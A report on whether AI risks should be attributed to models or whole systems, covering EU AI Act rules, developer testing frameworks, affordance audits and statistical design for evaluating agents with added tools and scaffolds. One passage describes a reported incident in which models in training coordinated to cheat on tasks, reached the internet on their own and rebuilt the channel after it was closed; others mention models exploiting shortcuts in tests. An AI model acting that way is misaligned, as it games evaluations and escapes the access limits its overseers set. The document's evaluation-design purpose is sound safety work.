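Attackers need the design tool most, since they have 38 fewer successes without it. But an older free tool is nearly as good, and copies of both are widely available. The model is the hardest part to replace, because attackers have only 12 successes with the best substitute. But its developer can't identify most of the attackers, since they use false names and split the work into harmless-looking requests. The DNA supplier is the easiest to control, because there are few such companies in this example and each sees the sequence it is about to make. Which part stands out therefore depends on whether parts are judged by how much attackers need them, how hard they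 are to replace, or how easy they are to control.

To combine the answers, multiply the share of attackers reached by the number of successes they lose when they switch to the substitute:

- design tool: 0.05 × (40 − 36) = 0.2
- advanced model: 0.30 × (40 − 12) = 8.4
- DNA supplier: 0.90 × (40 − 25) = 13.5

Screening DNA orders prevents the most harm, although the DNA supplier comes first on only one of the three questions. Restricting the model would prevent more harm if the developer found a way to reach more than about 48% of the attackers. But if someone then released an equally good model for anyone to download, restricting the original would prevent nothing, and screening would work as well as before.

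Kapoor and Narayanan make this last point more generally. Nuclear controls work partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. AI has no equivalent, so a policy that depends on keeping models scarce has a single point of failure. They favour investing in what they call resilience, including better screening of DNA orders, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Such screening is far from complete. CSIS notes that the US government's updated screening framework was due in August 2025 and remained unfinished a year later.

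A regulator can also combine restrictions. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends applying what it calls *capability control* to the training data, the weights and the finished system together, because control at each level fails in its own way when used alone. In the protein example, suppose attackers who lose both the model and the DNA supplier succeed 7 times in 100, and the two restrictions catch attackers independently. The average number of successes then falls from 40 to about 21. This reduction is larger than either restriction achieves alone but smaller than the sum of the two, because some attackers run into both.

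The calculation leaves out the burden on everyone else. Restricting a general model affects all its customers, while screening DNA orders affects a much smaller group. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle for weighing this, which places the duty to prevent a harm on the *least-cost avoider*. This is whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else made the most important part.

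### Models and systems in European law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. The European Commission's FAQ describes a model as an essential component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, so both sets of rules can apply. A company that builds its own model into its own product also has both sets of duties, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

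Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that the definitions leave the boundary between model and system unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. This definition suits risk attribution because it counts scaffolds and tools as part of the system, not the model.

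Courts already have to decide whether the model or the system is at fault. Sun and colleagues recount that a Chinese court convicted the developers of a chatbot application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that other components of the application had drawn out the obscene output. This is a reasonable way to assign blame after the event, but it doesn't imply that the model would behave well in another application.

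**General-purpose models.** The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. The amended text of July 2026, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes among these criteria the model's benchmark results, its autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission adds that tool use can be decisive.

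The phrase is ambiguous, because a model has access to no tools until someone builds a system around it. It could mean the tools the developer attaches, the tools the model can use well, or any tools customers might attach. On the last reading, the Act comes close to the fourth step of the argument for judging the model.

The option to designate smaller models matters because the presumption depends only on training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, and somebody gives it a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On the tasks where the tool helps, the model performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold. The presumption still doesn't apply, so the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

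The EU AI Act's rules for systems depend mostly on use. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems have to document how they used or modified any third-party tools and how the software components fit together. The European Commission says a substantially modified system may need a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements.

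These rules would cover a hiring tool that became biased after its maker changed the scaffold. They would do little about the letter-writing fraud, which isn't a listed use and whose operator would ignore them anyway. They also don't apply yet, because the amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. In late 2026, EU safety duties for the most advanced models are in force, but many of the duties for complete systems are not.

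### Testing a model with additions under the EU's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the duties for models with systemic risk. Its safety chapter applies only to models, not systems. But companies that sign it agree that their assessments should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, other software that people may combine with the model, and the computing resources available while it runs.

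The code requires strong elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. The code's examples include adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts, rate limits and computation allowed per task, and training the model further. Developers have reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts per task in tests on biological and other weapons.

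A developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. The European Commission suggests defining these points by time, training computation, stage of development, number of users, computation at run time, or affordances. The developer must also run a full assessment before release and again after certain later changes, including access to additional tools. But if a customer adds the tool, the developer may never know, and would have had to anticipate it in the original tests.

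METR (2025) published a sample framework that turns the code into a company policy, with its own trigger points for lighter and full evaluations. The freedom to choose these points is convenient but also a weakness, because a developer could define them all by training computation and still follow the suggestions. Adding a new tool would then never trigger an evaluation.

### What the companies promise to test

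The earliest company frameworks used computation to decide when to test models. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* compares OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling of computation with Anthropic's commitment to test at every fourfold increase. This kind of rule suits dangers that grow with the model, but the letter-writing system would go from harmless to dangerous without any further training.

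By 2025, the three leading American developers had broader rules, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often, so the rules in force in late 2026 may differ from the 2025 versions in the table.

| | What the company tested | With what additions | What led to a new assessment |
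|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its new models, in versions without safety training | Scaffolds, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could have | A fourfold increase in effective computation, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation and further training |
| OpenAI | Its frontier models and major agents, in versions that rarely refuse | The best available scaffolds and the most capable settings | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a major change in deployment, such as releasing the weights |
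| Google DeepMind | Its most capable models | Scaffolds and other additions like those that others would probably build | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance |

All three companies tested models with additions rather than alone, but they differed more in what triggered a new test. OpenAI's rule came closest to judging whole systems, because an agent or a new feature could trigger an assessment even if the underlying model was old. Anthropic's rule called for a new test every six months, because it assumed that scaffolds and prompts keep improving whether or not anyone announces it. This accounts for improvements made outside the company, which a rule based on the company's own product changes would miss, but a dangerous tool could appear just after one test and go unassessed until the next.

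### Auditing every new affordance

Sharkey and colleagues proposed a stricter trigger in 2023, under which any decision that expands the affordances available to an AI system should require an audit. The audit should be more thorough for systems that are more capable or already have more affordances. They count four kinds of change as expansions: wider distribution, new tools or scaffolds, training that lets the system interact with the outside world, and weaker safeguards. A developer would release a system in stages, first to trusted researchers and later to the public, with an audit before each stage. They add that even a new system prompt may change a system's abilities enough to require another audit.

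This rule would cover the letter-writing system from the day its developer added the email account. It also applies before release, while rules about placing a model on the market may not. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces exempts models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market, but a model with an internet connection can do damage even during training.

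Taken literally, the proposal would require an enormous number of audits, because users connect new tools to their assistants every day, often without telling the developer. An auditor could approve ordinary additions in advance and examine only unusual ones. But since permissions can be dangerous in combination, the auditor would have to approve sets of permissions rather than single tools.

Releasing a model's weights is the extreme case, because anyone can then add any tools or scaffolding. Sharkey and colleagues would allow release only after an audit demonstrates that the risks are small enough. Auditors can't examine systems that strangers have yet to build, so they have to assess what the model could do with any plausible addition. For open models, therefore, a proposal that starts from whole systems leads to the same test as the argument for judging the model.

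Affordances can also expand without a decision that someone could submit for audit. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the models found their own way onto the internet. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had been using shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate ways of cheating on impossible tasks. OpenAI closed the gap they had used and resumed training, but the models recreated the channel within days. Any list of affordances an auditor approved for that environment would have been wrong, so the audit would also have had to test the models' reachable capabilities.

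## How to evaluate an augmented system

Whether regulators judge models or whole systems, someone has to test which parts a danger depends on. An evaluator who tests the finished system, then removes one part and tests again, can't tell whether that part is dominant or one of several necessary parts, as the letter-writing fraud showed. The evaluator needs to score several versions of the system under the same conditions and settle most of the test design before the first run.

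### Choose the claim and list the parts

The first step is to decide whether the claim being evaluated concerns a model or one particular system. A bank that wants to approve its own assistant can test it with the tools and permissions it will have when deployed, while a developer deciding whether to release a model has to test it with the additions outsiders could plausibly make.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also bases the test setup on the claim being evaluated. To find out whether a system can do something, it recommends the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably build. To compare two systems, it recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds fixed in advance. Neither recommendation is enough for attribution. The first can produce a single high score with nothing to compare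 it to, and a comparison in one shared scaffold doesn't show what that scaffold contributes.

The list of parts should contain only things that someone could withhold or replace. It should include any program that sits between other parts, because the translator in Lasso's tests made one model look far worse than it was.

To list the plausible additions, the evaluator has to think about who would make them. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the evaluator as a stand-in for the attacker, and the result puts an upper limit on the risk only if the evaluator is at least as dangerous as the attacker. An evaluator who builds worse scaffolds than attackers do will therefore get a score that is too low.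 Guidelines from METR (2024) call for at least a command line, room for step-by-step reasoning, and some way to manage tasks too long for the context window.

### Fix the baseline, the budget and the scoring

The baseline should be what attackers already have, such as the best free model in a plain loop. Evaluators should then give each system the same budget, preferably repeating the test at several budget levels. METR's (2024) example protocol allows at least twice what a human would be paid to do the task. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI says evaluators should report such a score as performance at that budget, not as a ceiling.

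Engineers should also put similar effort into each system, and should not tune any of them on the tasks used for the final scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. With 200 tasks, that leaves about 50 for the final scores. A success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is too imprecise for studying combinations. But the split is only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator can hold back a larger share.

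Prompts may differ between models, because a prompt that suits one may not suit another, but the Network says scoring should always be the same. The evaluator must also check for cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding the solution online. Without reading the transcripts, an evaluator would have concluded that internet access made the model better at hacking. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours, then lowered this to about 6 hours after discounting successes that exploited shortcuts.

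Bugs cause the opposite error. METR distinguishes *spurious* failures, such as crashes and refusals that a little work would fix, from real limits on what the model can do. It tells evaluators to fix the spurious ones even during the final test. An evaluator comparing several systems has to make these fixes in all of them, because a bug that affects only one combination looks like an interaction between its parts.

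### Exchange parts, then test combinations

The evaluator should replace first the model and then the scaffold, keeping the other fixed each time. Replacing a part is better than removing it because an attacker who lost that part would use the next best one.

These two exchanges give three systems, which are the finished one and two that each have a single part put back. To calculate the interaction, the evaluator also needs the score of a fourth system with both parts put back, which is easy to skip because nobody expects it to be dangerous. Suppose the finished system scores 60% and each exchange alone lowers the score to 40%. If the fourth system scores 20%, the effects of the two parts add. If the fourth system scores 40%, neither part helps without the other.

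Testing every combination of *k* optional parts takes 2ᵏ systems, which soon becomes expensive. Five parts make 32 systems, and running each one 100 times would cost $32,000 at $10 a run, the average for AISI's long hacking tests.

Testing the complete system first can save money. If it scores clearly below the danger threshold and no part interferes with another, every system built from fewer of those parts is also below the threshold. But parts often do interfere with each other. In Liu's experiments, the full set of five parts was never clearly the best, so the evaluator should also test some of the smaller systems.

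### Testing half of the combinations

A *half-fraction design* tests half of the possible systems, chosen so that the most important effects can still be separated. With five parts, the evaluator can test the 16 of 32 systems that have an odd number of parts: five with one part, ten with three and one with all five. Each part is present in eight of these systems and absent from eight. For any two parts, four systems have both, eight have only one and four have neither. The evaluator can therefore estimate the effect of each part and the interaction of each pair.

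The price is that some effects become indistinguishable:

- the effect of any one part, and the interaction of the other four
- the interaction of any two parts, and the interaction of the other three

If Liu had used this design, the results would not have distinguished the interaction among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection from the interaction between planning and memory. Engineers often accept this because they expect interactions among three or more parts to be small, but that is a poor assumption for a danger that may exist only when several parts are combined.

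Suppose an evaluator adds a calculator, which contributes nothing, to the letter-writing system and tests the 16 combinations that have an odd number of parts. Of these, only the system with all five parts contains all four necessary ones, so only that system sends tailored letters. The calculator is present in eight systems, one of which works, and absent from eight, none of which work. The same is true of the model, the search engine, the email account and the scaffold, so the calculator looks just as necessary as they are in these results.

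One more test, without the calculator, would expose the mistake. After a half-fraction, the evaluator should therefore take the most dangerous system found and swap its parts one at a time. This adds five systems here, for a total of 21, compared with 32 in a full test.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an evaluator varies a model and a tool, runs each of the four systems 100 times, and finds success rates near 50%. If the runs are independent, each rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The two quantities of interest are

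tool's main effect = ½ × [(both − model only) + (tool only − neither)]

interaction = (both − model only) − (tool only − neither)

The main effect and the interaction are calculated from the same four rates, each with a standard error of 5 points. The variances of the four rates add up to 4 × 5² = 100, so the interaction has a standard error of 10 points. The main effect is an average, which halves its standard error to 5 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the evaluator needs 400 runs per system to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effect can be measured with 100. If the interaction is also only half as large as the main effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many runs as detecting the main effect.

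For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With 100 runs per system, the effect must therefore be at least 14 points for a main effect and 28 for an interaction. Detecting a 12-point interaction, like the one in the earlier example of a tool and a scaffold, would take about 400 runs per system. A study with 100 runs per system that reports "no significant interaction" may easily have missed a 12-point one.

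Giving every system the same tasks makes the estimated effects more precise. A hard task lowers all four scores, so much of its influence cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. If any two systems' results on the same task have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of each effect is multiplied by √(1 − r). With *r* = 0.5, the interaction's standard error falls from 10 points to 7.1, the same reduction as doubling the number of runs. The analysis has to keep this pairing of scores by task, as Starace did by drawing 5,000 random samples of the questions and using each sample for all three scaffolds. Pairing doesn't help when comparing one system with a fixed threshold, because there is no second score to subtract.

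Repeating the same few tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If an evaluator runs 20 tasks five times each, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs provide about as much information about success on new tasks as 33 runs, each on a different task.

### Three verdicts

Before the tests, the evaluator should set the success rate that counts as dangerous. A score is then *clearly* above or below this threshold if its whole 95% confidence interval is. The scores support one of three verdicts:

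- *Mostly one part.* The baseline is clearly above the threshold once it has this part, and the complete system is clearly below once this part is exchanged for its baseline version.
- *Only the combination.* A system with a certain group of two or more parts is clearly above the threshold, and every system with only some of that group, or none of it, is clearly below.
- *Not determined.* The complete system is dangerous, but a score needed for the other verdicts is missing or too close to the threshold.

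Sometimes either of two parts is enough on its own to make the system dangerous, and the evaluator should then report two separate routes to the danger. If the baseline is already above the threshold, the new parts didn't create the danger, though they may have made it worse.

Suppose an evaluator starts with an old, freely available model in a plain loop. The possible changes are a new model, an expert scaffold and a code-analysis tool. Each of the eight systems attempts the same 200 tasks of each of three kinds, and 40% counts as dangerous. These invented scores are percentages:

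| | Writing an attack | Taking over a network | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| New model | 62 | 12 | 37 |
| Expert scaffold | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Tool | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| Model and scaffold | 68 | 27 | 52 |
| Model and tool | 66 | 21 | 42 |
| Scaffold and tool | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| All three | 74 | 58 | 55 |

The system's ability to write attacks comes mostly from the new model, which scores 62% (interval 55 to 69) on its own, while the rest of the system scores 8% (interval 4 to 12).

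The risk of taking over a network should be attributed only to the combination of model, tools and scaffolding. The complete system scores 58% (51 to 65), while the best system with a part missing scores 27% (21 to 33). An evaluator who added each change to the baseline separately would have seen no score above 12%.

It is unclear whether the danger in finding flaws comes from the new model alone or from its combination with the tool and scaffold. No combination without the new model is dangerous, but the new model alone scores 37% (30 to 44), so it may or may not be dangerous by itself. If its true rate is 37%, the evaluator would need about 1,000 runs to place it clearly below the threshold. Even then, the evaluator would need more runs of the new model with the tool (42%) to determine whether the expert scaffold is essential.

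In the meantime, METR's protocol sensibly requires that if the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks or treats the model as above the threshold. Evaluators who repeat a test until they get the result they want will eventually get it by luck, so METR requires a statistical correction for stopping early.

The evaluator should publish all eight rows with their intervals and give the interactions on more than one scale. On the network task, the three parts together score 20 points more than expected from the smaller combinations, about three times the standard error. In log-odds, the same interaction is smaller than its standard error. The verdict is the same on both scales, because converting the scores to odds converts the threshold too.

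NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each task and the performance of each AI model. Starace used a mixed model to test whether scaffold effects differ between AI models. Such methods make good use of paired tasks, but Starace's version measures effects in log-odds, so it could miss an interaction that is clear in percentage points.

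### Additions that do not exist yet

The table covers only parts that the evaluator has. METR proposed a safety margin for later improvements, whether by the developer before the next test or by outsiders who steal the weights. The evaluator estimates how much better the system could become, adds this to the measured score, and compares the total with the threshold.

One way to set the safety margin is to use past gains from scaffolding. METR's work on scaffolds raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38%, so a developer might add 8 points to a model's measured score. But each of those two scores has a margin of error of 6 points. If we treat the errors as independent, the gain could be from about zero to 16 points, and a cautious developer would add 16. With a danger threshold of 50%, protective measures would then start at a measured score of 34%.

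The margin can also be estimated from the equivalent increase in training computation. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training computation. If, for example, a developer's scores rise by 5 points with each doubling of computation, the margin is about 12 to 22 points. The two methods give similar answers here only because of the 5-point figure, which is invented, and there is no strong reason to expect them to agree in general.

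Both methods rest on little data. METR explained that its estimate could be too high, because it had chosen tasks on which its agents were likely to show some progress, or too low, because it had left many obvious techniques untried. SaferAI's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to estimate how fast such gains grow and concluded that the data were insufficient. A margin for several future additions also depends on how well different enhancements combine, which nobody knew.

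A deeper objection, which better data would not remove, is that past gains can't bound future ones, because a new part may be the one that was missing. The letter-writing system sends no letters until it has an email account. Gains from years of better prompts and search engines would suggest that a small margin is enough, even though connecting the account would make the system work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) accepts the general point that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later.

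An evaluator can partly meet this objection by simulating the missing part. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to patch over certain failures and let the system continue from that point. The same method works for a future tool, provided that someone has thought of it. A human expert performs the one step that the system can't do, and the evaluator sees whether the system completes the rest. If it does, a tool that performs that step would make the system dangerous, however large the margin is.

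METR also wants evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient, and to check it later by having another team try to beat the score. If other teams keep exceeding the margin, it is too small. A margin that has always held is some evidence that it covers ordinary improvements, but little evidence that it would cover a new kind of tool.

### When to test again

The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, since people often find better prompts and tools within months of a release. An expiry date covers gradual improvement. Apart from any legal triggers, some events should bring the next test forward:

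- The developer changes the weights or weakens a safeguard.
- The system gets a new tool or permission, especially one that completes a combination already known to be dangerous.
- The scaffold becomes able to sustain longer runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tests when its scaffold compressed the history to keep what mattered.
- Somebody releases a better free model or tool, which changes the baseline.
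- Another team or a real attacker beats the measured score by more than the margin.

Few of these changes require rerunning the whole table. Adding a sixth part doubles the number of systems from 32 to 64, but the evaluator can begin by testing the new part in the complete system and in the highest-scoring smaller ones. If a better free model appears, the evaluator should rerun the baseline first. In the invented evaluation, if a free model matched the new one at writing attacks, there would be little reason to restrict the new model because of that ability.

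### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing agents is still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers agents as well as language models, and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network, whose members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published a document in July to complement that draft. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, prompts and settings, and work out in advance how many test items they need. But it leaves scaffold design, and agent evaluations generally, to other documents.

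UK AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative results as well as positive ones. Negative results are especially useful for attribution, since the results table should include both combinations that add nothing and combinations that work. METR's guidelines are less helpful for this purpose. In them, METR advises evaluators who have several versions of a scaffold to use the one that scores highest. That is right for estimating danger, but evaluators should also publish the lower scores, because they show how much the scaffold contributes.

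The Frontier Model Forum warns that tests of individual models can miss what several models could do together. It describes this as a limitation of current methods and does not propose a test design that would overcome it.

OpenAI's list of what a report on a single system should contain is the most complete. It includes the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, the scaffold, the safeguards, the budget and, where possible, the cost of each success. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex. If these evaluators also ran a second model in Codex, and both models in one other scaffold, they would have the four systems needed to measure an interaction between model and scaffold.

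Developers' reports have often omitted details of the one system they tested. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. All three were weak on listing the conditions under which the developer elicited the model's performance. Without those details, an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the model, the scaffold or the budget caused the difference.
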